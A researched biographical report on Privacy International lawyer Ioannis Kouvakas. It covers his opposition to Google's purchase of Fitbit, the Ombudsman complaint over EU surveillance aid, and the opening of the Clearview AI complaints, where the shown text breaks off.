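# The career of Ioannis Kouvakas, lawyer at Privacy International

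## Legal training, posts and legal writing

Ioannis Kouvakas, a lawyer trained in Greece and England, joined Privacy International (PI) in 2019. PI is a London-based charity that researches, campaigns and litigates against government and corporate abuse of data and technology. Its staff page, *People*, still listed him as Senior Legal Officer and Assistant General Counsel on 27 November 2026. His public work for PI includes matters involving Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, EU surveillance aid to other countries, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

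### How Privacy International uses the law

PI cannot give orders to companies or ministries, so its lawyers take their arguments to regulators and judges, who can.

PI files complaints to ask regulators to investigate. Complaints about misuse of personal data go to a data protection authority, the national body that enforces data protection law. Britain's is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, or the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. Both limit what organisations may do with information about people and give those people rights, such as the right to a copy of what an organisation holds on them. PI also goes to competition authorities, which decide whether one company may buy another and whether a dominant company is abusing its position. The European Commission does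 this for the EU as a whole.

PI can also intervene in a case between other parties. The court lets an intervener make arguments, often about how a ruling would affect people not involved in the case, but the intervener does not run the case and has no say in whether the parties settle.

One of the best known of PI's own lawsuits began in 2015, four years before Kouvakas arrived. PI challenged the law under which telecoms companies handed over traffic data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. Traffic data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears claims that intelligence agencies or police have violated human rights. Celeste (2019) recounts in *The Court of Justice and the ban on bulk data retention* that the tribunal doubted that EU law applied to national security at all, but with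 both sides' agreement it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In October 2020 that court held that EU law did apply, and that it prohibited general and indiscriminate transfers of this kind.

The same tribunal ruled in PI's favour again in November 2026, ordering the UK government to acknowledge whether it had given Apple a secret order, reportedly to weaken the company's encrypted services. PI called the government's national-security reason for silence unsupported in *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*.

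### Training and doctoral research

Kouvakas has a law degree from the University of Athens and an LL.M. (master's degree in law) in Human Rights Law from University College London. The conference organiser GRC World Forums listed both degrees in a September 2021 speaker biography, and Privacy International lists them in its profile of him, *Ioannis Kouvakas*. Neither biography gives the dates of the degrees.

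He is also an external doctoral fellow at the Research Group on Law, Science, Technology & Society (LSTS) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The group is part of the university's law faculty but also works with philosophers and computer scientists, and its *About us* page describes it as a centre of expertise on privacy and data protection law. At LSTS, Kouvakas studies how judges interpret the standards of reasonableness and proportionality when they deal with privacy and new technologies.

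Both standards govern how closely a judge will examine a government's decision. Reasonableness is the looser of the two. In its traditional English form, the judge leaves a decision standing unless no sensible authority could have reached it. (The word has another use in privacy law, where judges consider whether a person could reasonably expect to be left alone in a given situation.) Proportionality demands more of the government. When a measure intrudes on a right, the judge checks that:

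- it has a legitimate aim;
- it is capable of advancing that aim;
- a less intrusive measure would not do the job;
- the benefit is worth the intrusion.

In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive as disproportionate. The EU had adopted the directive in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, to make phone companies keep records of all their customers' calls in case the police needed them. A judge applying the traditional reasonableness standard might well have let such a law stand, since terrorism is a real threat and call records do help investigators. The court accepted that public security was a legitimate aim and that the directive did not cover the content of communications. But the directive applied to everyone, including people without even a remote link to serious crime, and it did not require a court or other independent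 body to approve access to the records beforehand. Celeste notes that the court extended this reasoning to national laws in 2016, in the joined cases *Tele2 Sverige* and *Watson*, where it held that only targeted retention was allowed.

A government needs more justification for a deeper intrusion. In 2018 the same court considered a Spanish robbery case in which police wanted the names of whoever had put new SIM cards into a stolen phone. Spanish law let them obtain such data only for serious crimes. The judges held that obtaining a few names, with no record of calls or movements, was a minor intrusion, so the crime did not have to be serious.

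The standard is not settled even among specialists. Two LSTS researchers, Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen, have written about whether "necessary" in this test requires an organisation to choose the least intrusive means available or only a less intrusive one. According to LSTS's *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, the GDPR contains both versions. The milder one applies when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using someone's data. The stricter one applies to data minimisation, the rule against collecting more than the purpose requires, so a company could meet the milder version but fail the stricter one with the same data.

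The online law and policy journal Just Security has an author page for Kouvakas that gives his job title but lists no articles.

### Earlier posts: noyb and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

Before joining PI, Kouvakas worked as a lawyer for noyb and for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). PI gives no dates for either job, but noyb was founded in 2017 and he had moved to PI by 2019, so he cannot have spent much more than two years at noyb.

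noyb, in full the European Center for Digital Rights, is a not-for-profit organisation in Vienna. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded it after winning a 2015 case in which the Court of Justice struck down the EU's "Safe Harbour" arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Its typical tool is the GDPR complaint on behalf of a named individual, which Article 80(1) of the regulation allows a not-for-profit body to bring. A recent example is noyb's *Complaint* (2025) against the Singapore company behind the shopping site AliExpress, over a customer's right to see their own data.

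noyb lodged one such complaint with the Austrian authority against VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, as part of a project on website cookies that produced hundreds of complaints. Because VRT is Belgian, the Austrian authority passed the complaint to the lead regulator in Belgium, which dismissed it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, then overturned the dismissal. A law firm quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on EDPB ruling* (2026) called the outcome "unwelcome news" for businesses. Kouvakas had left noyb years before either of these complaints reached that stage, but they fairly represent the kind of work it does.

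FRA, also in Vienna, is an EU agency that collects evidence on how well governments respect fundamental rights and advises EU institutions and member states on those rights. It does not sue anyone or decide individual complaints. In 2018 it published a handbook on European data protection law with the Council of Europe and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

### Posts at Privacy International

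The first date in the table below is when Kouvakas was appointed. The others are the dates of documents that give his title, which he may already have held for some time.

| Date | Title | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Legal Officer | The year he joined, according to Privacy International |
| 2020 and May 2021 | Legal Officer | Documents of those dates |
| September 2021 | Legal Officer and Acting General Counsel | Conference biography from GRC World Forums |
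| December 2022 | Senior Legal Officer | A document of that month |
| April 2025 | Senior Legal Officer and Assistant General Counsel | Stored copy of his author page at Just Security |
| November 2026 | Senior Legal Officer and Assistant General Counsel | Stored copy of the staff page of Privacy International |

Based on these dates, he was promoted to Senior Legal Officer between September 2021 and December 2022. He became Assistant General Counsel by April 2025, but the exact date is less certain. The shorter title given in December 2022 may be incomplete, since people often shorten double titles. In 2021, GRC World Forums billed him as "Legal Officer" for an event, although his biography for the same event also listed him as Acting General Counsel.

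The two parts of his title refer to different kinds of work. A legal officer at PI works on cases, legal research and advocacy in particular fields. A general counsel advises the organisation itself on legal strategy and the risks it runs. In 2021 Kouvakas was acting general counsel, which normally means a temporary appointment. By November 2026 PI's Legal Director was General Counsel and Kouvakas was Assistant General Counsel.

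### Two descriptions of his work

According to Privacy International's profile of Kouvakas, he leads its work against "system exploitation", government hacking and corporate social media intelligence. Its staff page of November 2026 does not mention those subjects and lists him as leading its work on data and competition.

The profile is probably out of date. Apart from the newer job title, its wording is almost identical to the September 2021 conference biography, so someone at PI probably updated only the title. According to the staff page, however, he has been leading on data and competition "for the past few years". Hacking and social media intelligence seem to have been his earlier brief, but the two areas of work must have overlapped, because the 2021 text already mentions competition authorities and he was working on the Fitbit merger in 2020.

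In government hacking, police or intelligence officers break into a phone, computer or network, usually through a flaw in its software. This goes further than a wiretap because the officers may be able to read everything on the device or switch on its microphone. An agency that wants to keep using a flaw also has a reason not to tell the manufacturer about it, which leaves other people who use the same device exposed.

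"System exploitation" has no settled legal meaning. Alongside "government hacking", it probably refers more broadly to using the weaknesses or ordinary functions of a device or service against its users.

In corporate social media intelligence, companies collect and analyse what people post online, either for their own use or to sell to clients such as the police. Among the cases with a documented link to Kouvakas, the closest to this is the challenge to Clearview AI, which collected photographs of faces from the internet. His talk at PrivSec Global, a GRC World Forums event, on 22 September 2021 was advertised as being about PI's work against the company.

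Coordinating litigation, which appears in some form in both accounts, partly means keeping cases in different places consistent with one another. PI may be arguing about the same practice before a British court, a data protection authority and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears claims that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the profile, Kouvakas is responsible for only "some of" the litigation and interventions, and PI credits another Senior Legal Officer with a share of the cases in the UK courts and in Strasbourg.

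His current field is "data and competition". Competition law traditionally deals with companies that use their market power to raise prices or restrict output, but price and output are poor measures for free services. Privacy International's *Interoperability, Privacy, and the Limits of the Digital Markets Act* argues that large technology companies hold on to their users by keeping data within one family of products, which makes leaving a nuisance even when a rival is better. A company with little fear of losing customers can track them more and show them more advertising based on their behaviour. On this view, weak competition is itself a privacy problem, so a privacy charity has good reason to take part in competition cases.

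The EU's Digital Markets Act now obliges the largest platforms to let rival companies connect to their services, a remedy known as interoperability. Privacy International supports handling this carefully, because opening a service to outsiders creates privacy and security risks as well as choice. Merger review lets a competition regulator act earlier, by checking a proposed purchase before the two companies can complete it and combine their data.

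## 2020: opposing Google's purchase of Fitbit

Google agreed to buy Fitbit on 1 November 2019 for about $2.1 billion. Fitbit made fitness trackers and smartwatches, which recorded their wearers' steps, heart rate and sleep. The deal needed the European Commission's approval, and Google formally notified the Commission on 15 June 2020.

Within days, Privacy International (2020) issued a press release calling on the Commission to block the purchase. In it, Kouvakas, then a Legal Officer, asked whether people could trust their most intimate data to a company with a "shady competition and data protection past". PI was referring to Google's fines from competition authorities and a €50 million fine from the French data protection authority. In *EU Commission must block Google's acquisition of Fitbit, says data protection NGO*, Tidey quotes a Google spokesperson, who replied that the company wanted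 to build helpful wearable devices and would not use Fitbit health data for advertising.

### PI's part in the review

On 3 July PI followed up with a detailed legal argument, its *Submission to the European Commission regarding the proposed acquisition of Fitbit, Inc* (2020). The law firm Hausfeld represented PI free of charge. PI predicted that the deal would strengthen Google in search and advertising, give it an early advantage in data-driven health services, and let it shut out rival makers of wearables. It also expected Google to face even less pressure to offer good privacy terms.

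PI argued that promises from Google could not solve these problems, and gave two examples. When Google bought the smart-home company Nest in 2014, Nest's chief executive said Nest would keep its users' data apart from Google's. By 2019 Google was pressing Nest users to move to Google accounts. Google also bought the advertising company DoubleClick, and for years promised in its privacy policy to keep DoubleClick's browsing records separate from the names in Gmail and other accounts. It dropped that promise in 2016.

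In the submission, PI also applied to become an "interested third person", a status that EU merger law gives to people and organisations with a sufficient interest in a deal. PI said it spoke for consumers, including everyone who gives Google data instead of money in return for its services, and was neither a competitor nor a business customer of Google. The Commission's hearing officer, who protects procedural rights in competition cases, granted PI the status on 8 July. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2020), the European consumer organisation BEUC gained the same status on 2 September. An interested third person has a right to be heard and can submit further arguments during the review, but has no vote on the outcome.

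On 4 August the Commission opened an in-depth investigation, a sign of serious doubt, since it clears most deals after a first review of about 25 working days. In *Google/Fitbit merger* (2020), Privacy International (PI) counted the investigation as a result of its own work. PI's work probably helped, but the Commission had also sent questions to more than 200 companies, and Meyer's *Google faces EU antitrust probe over the data implications of its Fitbit* (2020) mentions warnings from campaigners in the EU, the United States and Brazil.

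### Kouvakas's argument

Kouvakas argued against the purchase under his own name in an article published on 17 September 2020, while the investigation was under way. It appeared on the website of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation in Europe. According to the author note, he led PI's work on "challenging data dominance".

In *Challenging the Google-Fitbit Merger through Competition Law* (2020), Kouvakas starts from the claim that personal data becomes more valuable as a company combines more of it. A company that earns its money from targeted advertising therefore has a reason to collect as much as it can, including by buying other companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 83% of its $161.86 billion revenue in 2019 from such advertising. Kouvakas also cites a 2018 study in which University of Oxford researchers examined almost a million Android apps for third-party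 trackers, pieces of code that send information about the user to another company. They found Google's trackers in 87.57% of the apps. That figure shows how much other data Google could combine with Fitbit's, but not how much more the combined data would be worth.

Fitbit's devices tracked heart rate, calories and sleep, and since 2018 the company had also let users track menstrual cycles and fertility. Kouvakas argues that Google could use this data to let advertisers pick out people by health condition, activity level or emotional state. It could also make better sense of searches coming from a particular place. Both uses would strengthen Google, which was already dominant in search and search advertising.

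Kouvakas then argues that companies can compete on privacy just as they do on quality. He makes PI's usual point that a dominant company has little reason to do so, and adds that the purchase would stop anyone else from buying Fitbit, or working with it, to challenge Google.

He concludes that competition regulators should consider a company's data when they review a merger, rather than leave the matter to data protection authorities. His main legal support is a German case. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining user data from different sources. It said that monitoring how dominant companies process data was an essential task for a competition authority. In June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice sided with the authority, finding that Facebook abused its dominance by not letting users limit the use of their data for personalised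 content and advertisements.

The German case supports him only in part, because the June 2020 ruling was provisional and concerned abuse of dominance. In an abuse case the regulator judges what a company has already done, while in a merger review it has to predict what the company will do. A closer precedent for PI's submission was the Commission's 2014 review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, in which it accepted that messaging apps compete on privacy. The Australian competition regulator was reviewing the Fitbit deal at the same time, and Kouvakas could also point to its preliminary finding that giving more user data to a company with power in several markets might reduce competition.

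### Why the Commission cleared the deal

The Commission approved the purchase on 17 December 2020, subject to conditions. Its reasons are in the decision, the European Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020).

The Commission largely agreed with PI about advertising. Google had more than 90% of search advertising in every national market for which the Commission could calculate a share. Advertisers and advertising companies told the Commission that Fitbit's data would further improve Google's targeting. One gave the example of a maker of €500 triathlon suits, which could limit its advertisements to people whose Fitbit data suggested they were triathletes. Some of these companies competed with Google and so had an interest in saying this. Google replied that the data could help target advertisements worth at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue. The Commission still found that the deal would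 strengthen Google's dominance.

The Commission quoted PI's submission twice, including a passage about Google's weak incentive to improve privacy. Kouvakas's article contains almost the same passage, but PI made the submission in its own name, so the overlap does not show who drafted it.

Google settled the advertising concern by making binding commitments. The Commission had given no weight to Google's earlier public pledge because it was not legally binding. Google first offered a five-year commitment, which the Commission considered too short. It finally agreed not to use health and fitness data from Fitbit and its other wearable devices for advertising for ten years, which the Commission may extend by up to ten more. Google must also store this data in a "data silo", separate from any data it uses for advertising, and an independent trustee checks that it complies.

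This commitment protects only users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and it lets other Google services, such as Search, Maps and YouTube, use the health data if the user agrees. The Commission accepted that an algorithm trained on the data for some other purpose might indirectly improve Google's advertising, but it expected the effect to be extremely small and thought a specific ban would be disproportionate.

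Two further commitments, also for ten years, require Google to let outside health apps keep receiving Fitbit data when users permit it, and bar it from making rival watches work less well with Android phones.

The European Commission was much less receptive on privacy. In its press release, *Mergers* (2020), it said that worries about users losing track of their health data were "not within the remit of merger control". The GDPR already required explicit consent for the use of such data. In a footnote to its decision, the Commission answered PI's point about competition on privacy. It had found no evidence that makers of wearables competed on privacy, and it thought the GDPR's standard was so high that companies had little room to differ. Google also did not yet sell wearables, so the deal would not end any rivalry between the two companies over privacy.

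The last of these points is hard to dispute. The point about the GDPR is weaker. The law allows a company to use health data for advertising with explicit consent, and Google had just promised not to do so at all, so it could evidently offer more than the law required.

The Commission also rejected the concern that Google would use Fitbit's data to dominate digital health. Other device makers collected similar data in similar amounts, many companies were active in the field, and Amazon had launched its own health tracker in the United States that August. Privacy International complained in *European Commission green lights Google and Fitbit merger* (2020) that the review should have covered health markets, but the Commission had examined them and come to a different conclusion.

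In the same press release, Kouvakas welcomed the attention to data but said the Commission had "missed a historic opportunity to protect people and markets". He warned that Google could still exploit health data outside advertising. The commitments did allow this, but only for users who agreed.

Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit*, an analysis on a competition law blog, independently supports PI's complaint about health. The Commission objected to the combination of data in advertising, even though Fitbit sold no advertising, but dismissed the same objection in health, partly because Google and Fitbit did not compete in collecting or marketing health data. It also listed phones, fitness apps and medical records as alternative sources without asking whether they could replace a device that people wear all day. Google already dominated search advertising but had only a small position in health,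 which may partly explain the different treatment but does not excuse the thin comparison of data sources.

Google completed the purchase in January 2021, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* (2021).

### Data and privacy in competition law since 2020

The German Facebook case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, Facebook having been renamed Meta. In July 2023 the court held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has broken the GDPR when deciding whether the company has abused its position. The authority must cooperate with the data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions. The court also recognised that access to personal data had become important to competition between digital companies. Hausfeld's *Developing connections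 between digital markets and competition law* treats the judgment as clear proof that data protection matters to competition. Hausfeld had argued PI's side in the Fitbit review, but its reading is sound on abuse of dominance. The judgment did not decide how far privacy counts in a merger.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which also sets rules on interoperability, bars the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", from combining personal data across their services without the user's consent. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, including ones too small for an ordinary merger review. The consent rule directly addresses the combining of data that worried Kouvakas, but the Act does not give the Commission a new power to block purchases.

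Campaigners now use the act. In July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for enforcement against Amazon over how it obtains consent, according to PPC Land's *Irish privacy group urges DMA action against Amazon consent violations* (2025). The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have drafted joint guidelines on how the act fits with the GDPR, and the research centre ICLE has commented on them. The Commission's 2026 annual report on the act covers gatekeepers' reports on how they profile consumers and the Commission's cooperation with other regulators.

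Kokkoris (2025), in *Privacy considerations in the context of merger control*, calls the relationship between privacy and competition contentious, but notes a shift in thinking among competition policymakers. Colangelo (2023), in *The privacy antitrust curse*, sees a danger in bringing the two together, because a dominant company can use privacy as an excuse for conduct that harms its rivals, such as refusing to share data with them. Kouvakas's article does not deal with this problem.

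PI used the Fitbit approach again in 2023, when Amazon wanted to buy iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. It warned the British and EU regulators about the data the robots collect, and the Commission again made it an interested third person. Hausfeld's *Privacy International granted interested third party status in European Commission’s review* (2023) records that Britain cleared the deal. The Commission objected, and Amazon abandoned the purchase in January 2024. In *Submissions to the UK and EU competition authorities on the Amazon/iRobot merger* (2023), PI claims to have contributed to that result. Neither account mentions Kouvakas. He may well have worked on the case, since PI's staff page credits him with leading its data and competition work in recent years, but the Fitbit review is the merger in which his part is documented.

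## 2021 to 2022: the complaint about EU surveillance aid

While the Commission was examining the Fitbit deal, PI was asking it and other EU bodies for documents about the surveillance help they give to governments outside the EU. The documents led to a complaint in October 2021 and a decision in November 2022, on which Kouvakas commented for PI.

### What PI found

Between August and November 2019, PI sent requests under the EU's access-to-documents law to several Commission departments and other EU bodies, including Frontex (the border agency), CEPOL (the police training agency) and the European External Action Service (EEAS, the diplomatic service). PI published its findings in November 2020 and, with 13 other organisations including Statewatch, called for reform of EU aid programmes.

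The evidence appears in Privacy International's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman under Article 228 TFEU* (2021) and its annexes. In April 2019 CEPOL ran a course for 20 members of Algeria's National Gendarmerie, a rural police force. The trainers advised them to gather intelligence online through "sock puppets", or fake profiles. To avoid detection, they advised the officers to buy a different SIM card for each account and post often, including outside working hours. The course also covered IMSI catchers, which identify all the mobile phones in an area, for example at a protest. In a session in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Spanish police showed a slide promoting malware for breaking into devices, a form of government hacking, which was an issue Kouvakas worked on at PI.

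Algeria was having mass protests that month, and pro-government networks of fake accounts later spread propaganda and reported activists to social media companies. PI acknowledged it had no indication that anyone from the course was involved. The slides are good evidence of what CEPOL taught, but they don't show how the officers used the training.

Other projects supplied equipment or databases. Many drew on the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, which the EU and other donors set up in 2015 to reduce irregular migration, mostly with development aid. In Niger the fund set aside €11.5 million for surveillance drones, cameras, software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher. In Senegal it backed a €28 million identity system using biometric data such as fingerprints. The plan was to collect this data in a huge census and merge it with existing identity card and passport records.

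The Senegalese project included a data protection study. But according to PI, the study did not treat biometric data as sensitive, and it proposed loosening a national rule requiring the data protection authority to authorise any use of such data. PI found no wider study of the risks to human rights.

### The complaint of October 2021

PI and five other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman on 19 October 2021 about the Commission, Frontex, CEPOL and the EEAS. The other complainants were Access Now, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, Homo Digitalis, the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and the sea rescue group Sea-Watch.

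The Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, investigates maladministration by EU bodies, which includes human rights breaches as well as poor procedure. She can question officials and inspect files, but she cannot order an institution to act or cancel its decisions. If an institution ignores her, she can at most report it to the European Parliament.

The six organisations asked her to confirm that EU bodies must assess human rights risks before they transfer any surveillance capability, and to find that their failure to do so was maladministration. Their legal argument began with Article 21 of the Treaty on European Union, under which human rights must guide the EU's dealings with other countries. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also binds EU institutions, even when they act outside the EU legal framework, and most of its rights apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. The organisations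 argued that an institution cannot respect these rights if it hands over a wiretapping system without first finding out how the recipient is likely to use it.

No treaty article expressly requires such an assessment, so the complaint relied heavily on the Ombudsman's earlier cases. In 2015 she found that the Commission had committed maladministration by not assessing human rights before concluding a trade agreement with Vietnam. In 2021 she reached a similar finding about a late sustainability assessment for the trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. Both times she accepted that the law contained no explicit duty but held that good administration called for the assessment anyway. These cases supported the request for a finding of maladministration better than the claim that a legal obligation existed.

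The organisations also wrote to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, and asked him to investigate. Here they could cite an explicit rule that EU bodies must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. But the rule covers only data that EU bodies handle themselves, so it would not apply to a database run by the Senegalese government.

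The complaint carries the names of the six organisations but no individual signatures, so it does not show whether Kouvakas drafted any of it. The letter to the Supervisor, Privacy International's *Human rights groups submit complaint to European Ombudsman* (2021), gives his work email address as one of two contacts for questions, so he was involved from the start, though his role is unclear from the letter.

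### The inquiry and the Commission's defence

O'Reilly opened an inquiry on 30 November 2021, but only into the Commission and the Africa trust fund. The European Ombudsman (2021) explained in her opening letter that the rest of the complaint was inadmissible because the organisations had not first raised it properly with the bodies concerned. PI had been writing to the Commission about the trust fund since September 2019. The Commission had told PI there was "no obligation or need" for data protection impact assessments of the fund's projects.

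PI's spokesperson at this stage was Ilia Siatitsa, its acting legal director. Access Now quoted Siatitsa as saying that the Commission had been reluctant to answer basic questions.

O'Reilly asked the Commission whether it assessed the impact on human rights before supporting surveillance and, if not, why not. She also asked what other protections it had. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* sets out the Commission's answers.

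The Commission argued that neither the EU's financial rules nor its trust fund guidelines required a human rights impact assessment, and said it took human rights into account in other ways. Each project had an "action document" describing its aims and risks. Commission experts checked this document against EU values and the principle of doing no harm, and a committee of donor countries then voted on the project. For population registers, the Commission also reviewed the country's laws and recommended changes based on EU standards, though it said it could not make a partner country adopt those standards first. It said the governments receiving the aid were mainly responsible for human rights, and that it could suspend funding if they committed abuses.

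The Commission had a point about the limits of its influence, since an aid donor cannot write another country's surveillance law. But it had also told PI that the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools after a project ended, which gave the Commission more reason to check beforehand.

### What the Ombudsman decided

The European Ombudsman's staff reviewed 20 projects. The Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents* (2022) lists 13 of them, including the Senegalese identity system, and the complainants supplied documents on others.

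In her decision of 28 November 2022, O'Reilly rejected the Commission's view that its safeguards were sufficient. The risk sections of the action documents dealt mainly with practical obstacles to the projects. Only three documents identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a remedy for it. One of these, for a regional operations centre in the Horn of Africa, warned that someone might misuse the data collected there, so the existing form left room for such analysis. In another document, the proposed remedy for human rights risks was "assessing human rights risks".

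She also thought the approval process was too quick for projects of this kind. The donor committee could have as little as five working days to read a document, and Commission guidance told its experts that one meeting should be enough. She saw no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned. Suspending funds came too late to prevent abuse, and did not seem possible where the project transferred technology or skills.

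O'Reilly concluded that the Commission had not shown that its measures "ensured a coherent and structured approach to assessing the human rights impacts". She called this a "serious shortcoming". She proposed that the guidelines for EU trust funds, in Africa and elsewhere, require an assessment of each project's potential human rights impact, together with measures to reduce any harm. She said the assessment should appear "in a standalone document or as a separate, distinct section" of the action document.

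O'Reilly made neither of the rulings the organisations had requested. She did not declare that the Commission was legally obliged to make these assessments, and she did not find maladministration, although she had in the Vietnam case. She said her inquiry did not concern whether the EU should have transferred the surveillance capabilities at all. She made a "suggestion for improvement", which is milder than the formal recommendation she can make when she finds maladministration.

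### Was it a landmark?

PI and its partners responded in a joint press release on 5 December (FIDH, *European Ombudsman finds Commission failed to protect human rights*, 2022). In PI's version, *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights*, Kouvakas called the ruling a "landmark decision" and "a turning point for the European Union's external policy". He said it set a precedent that would "hopefully" protect vulnerable communities for years to come.

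Homo Digitalis was more cautious in the same press release. It welcomed an important first step but wanted ways to hold the EU accountable for violations, which it said "just some revised templates" could not provide. This view is closer to what the decision required, because the Commission could have followed the suggestion in full by adding a section to a form, and would still have been free to fund a wiretapping centre after completing it. However, a written assessment makes it harder for officials to overlook an obvious danger, and it gives outsiders something to challenge if the Commission publishes it.

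The suggestion also covered only trust funds. According to Eunews (2024), the Africa fund was due to expire in 2025, and the EU already had a replacement, NDICI-Global Europe, a general instrument for foreign aid. O'Reilly's reasoning applies equally to the new instrument, but she did not mention it in her suggestion.

Kouvakas was on firmer ground in calling the decision a precedent, because O'Reilly used it as one when she turned to Frontex.

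### Frontex, the EEAS and CEPOL

After the Ombudsman had turned away most of the first complaint, PI wrote to Frontex in March 2022 to ask what checks it made, but Frontex did not reply. In August the six organisations filed separate complaints against Frontex and the EEAS, and on 5 October O'Reilly opened inquiries into both. In Privacy International's *EU Ombudsman opens inquiries into FRONTEX and EEAS*, Kouvakas, by then Senior Legal Officer, said that the EU had supported surveillance abroad for years without proper accountability or transparency, and that he hoped the inquiries would force its institutions to protect people's rights.

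The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed* followed on 8 December 2023. O'Reilly cited her decision on the Commission and said the same principle applied to Frontex when it supported border authorities with poor human rights records. She noted that the European Parliament had made a similar recommendation about development aid.

O'Reilly nevertheless accepted most of what Frontex was doing. The agency's Fundamental Rights Officer, who monitors its compliance with human rights, assessed its work with other countries under an internal "due diligence" procedure, which O'Reilly considered an "acceptable alternative" to a separate human rights assessment. But Frontex kept the procedure confidential, so nobody outside could judge how well it worked. She suggested that Frontex publish it, pay more attention to the people its activities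 might affect, and always carry out a human rights assessment before transferring surveillance techniques to countries with poor human rights records.

In November 2022, a month after the inquiry opened, Frontex took one practical step by asking for a human rights assessment of every "risk analysis cell" it had helped set up in African countries. In these cells, local analysts trained by Frontex study cross-border crime and illegal migration. The Fundamental Rights Officer had never assessed the cells. The timing suggests that the complaint had an effect, although Frontex may have already planned the step.

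The EEAS case ended similarly in November 2023. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European External Action Service (EEAS) assesses the potential human rights*, the service's due diligence process could replace a separate assessment if it used a similar method, but its guidelines had gaps. The Ombudsman suggested, among other things, that the EEAS assess the human rights impact at every stage of an activity. Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* calls the outcome a "mixed conclusion".

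CEPOL did not face an inquiry, although its training slides were some of the most striking evidence in the original complaint. PI's list of filings in the case includes the later complaints against Frontex and the EEAS but none against CEPOL.

### The Commission's practice since 2022

The Commission was slow to change. In September 2024 the European Court of Auditors reviewed the same Africa fund in *The EU trust fund for Africa*. It credited the fund with an innovative approach to identifying human rights risks, but found that these risks "were not comprehensively addressed".

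A 2023 agreement with Tunisia, separate from the trust fund, included EU money for border management. O'Reilly asked whether the Commission had assessed the human rights impact before concluding the agreement. The Commission had carried out a risk management exercise but had published no information about it. Agence Europe's *Migration, European Ombudsman criticises Commission for not publishing a proper human rights* reports that in October 2024 she criticised this lack of transparency and asked the Commission to set explicit criteria for suspending funds.

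In a later reply in the Tunisia case, the European Commission said it was preparing guidance on human rights in migration programmes and would introduce a formal procedure for complaints about EU-funded projects. It presented the guidance as a response to the auditors and did not credit the 2022 decision. PI and its partners had raised the problem three years before the auditors reported, so they may have contributed indirectly. Guidance is a looser commitment than the separate assessment for each project that O'Reilly had proposed, and it is unclear whether the Commission made that assessment compulsory.

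## 2021 to 2026: the legal challenge to Clearview AI

In May 2021, PI and three other organisations complained to five data protection authorities about Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition searches. Kouvakas was one of two lawyers who spoke for PI when it announced the complaints. Regulators in all five countries ruled against Clearview, but the British case was still in the courts more than five years later.

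### How Clearview works

Clearview became widely known in January 2020, when the New York Times revealed what it was doing. Until then it had quietly offered its product to police forces and private companies.

Clearview's general counsel later described the system in evidence to a British tribunal. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) sets out the findings. Programs called crawlers copy pictures from websites, and Clearview discards those without a face. An algorithm then turns each remaining face into a "vector", a long list of numbers that captures what distinguishes that face from others. The vector is a form of biometric data and serves as a searchable template. Clearview also keeps the picture's web address and any accompanying text, such as a caption or the name on a social media profile.

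A client, typically a police force, uploads a photograph of the person it is interested in. The system turns that face into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones and returns up to 120 similar pictures, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle marks a weaker one, but the client has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Clients can also set an alert for new matches.

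The crawlers cannot reach password-protected pages. Clearview's own crawlers skip websites that opt out of crawling, but some of its contractors' crawlers do not.

In 2021 Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion facial images. By October 2022 it had over 20 billion and was adding an estimated 75 million a day. Vlačihová gives a figure of 60 billion in *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article stored in June 2026. That is several times the world's population, so many people must appear more than once.

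### The complaints of May 2021

PI filed complaints in the UK and France. noyb, where Kouvakas had worked, filed in Austria, the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights filed in Italy, and Homo Digitalis filed in Greece. Some of the complaints drew on individuals' requests to Clearview for the data it held about them. Clearview had no office in the EU, so no regulator could take the lead for the others, and each had to make its own decision.

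The organisations argued that Clearview had no legal basis for using people's photographs. It had not asked for consent, so it had to rely on its "legitimate interests", which a company can do only if the interests of the people affected do not outweigh its own. Facial templates have stronger protection, because the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but someone who posts a photograph of themselves has not published a template of their face, and friends may post photographs of people without asking them.

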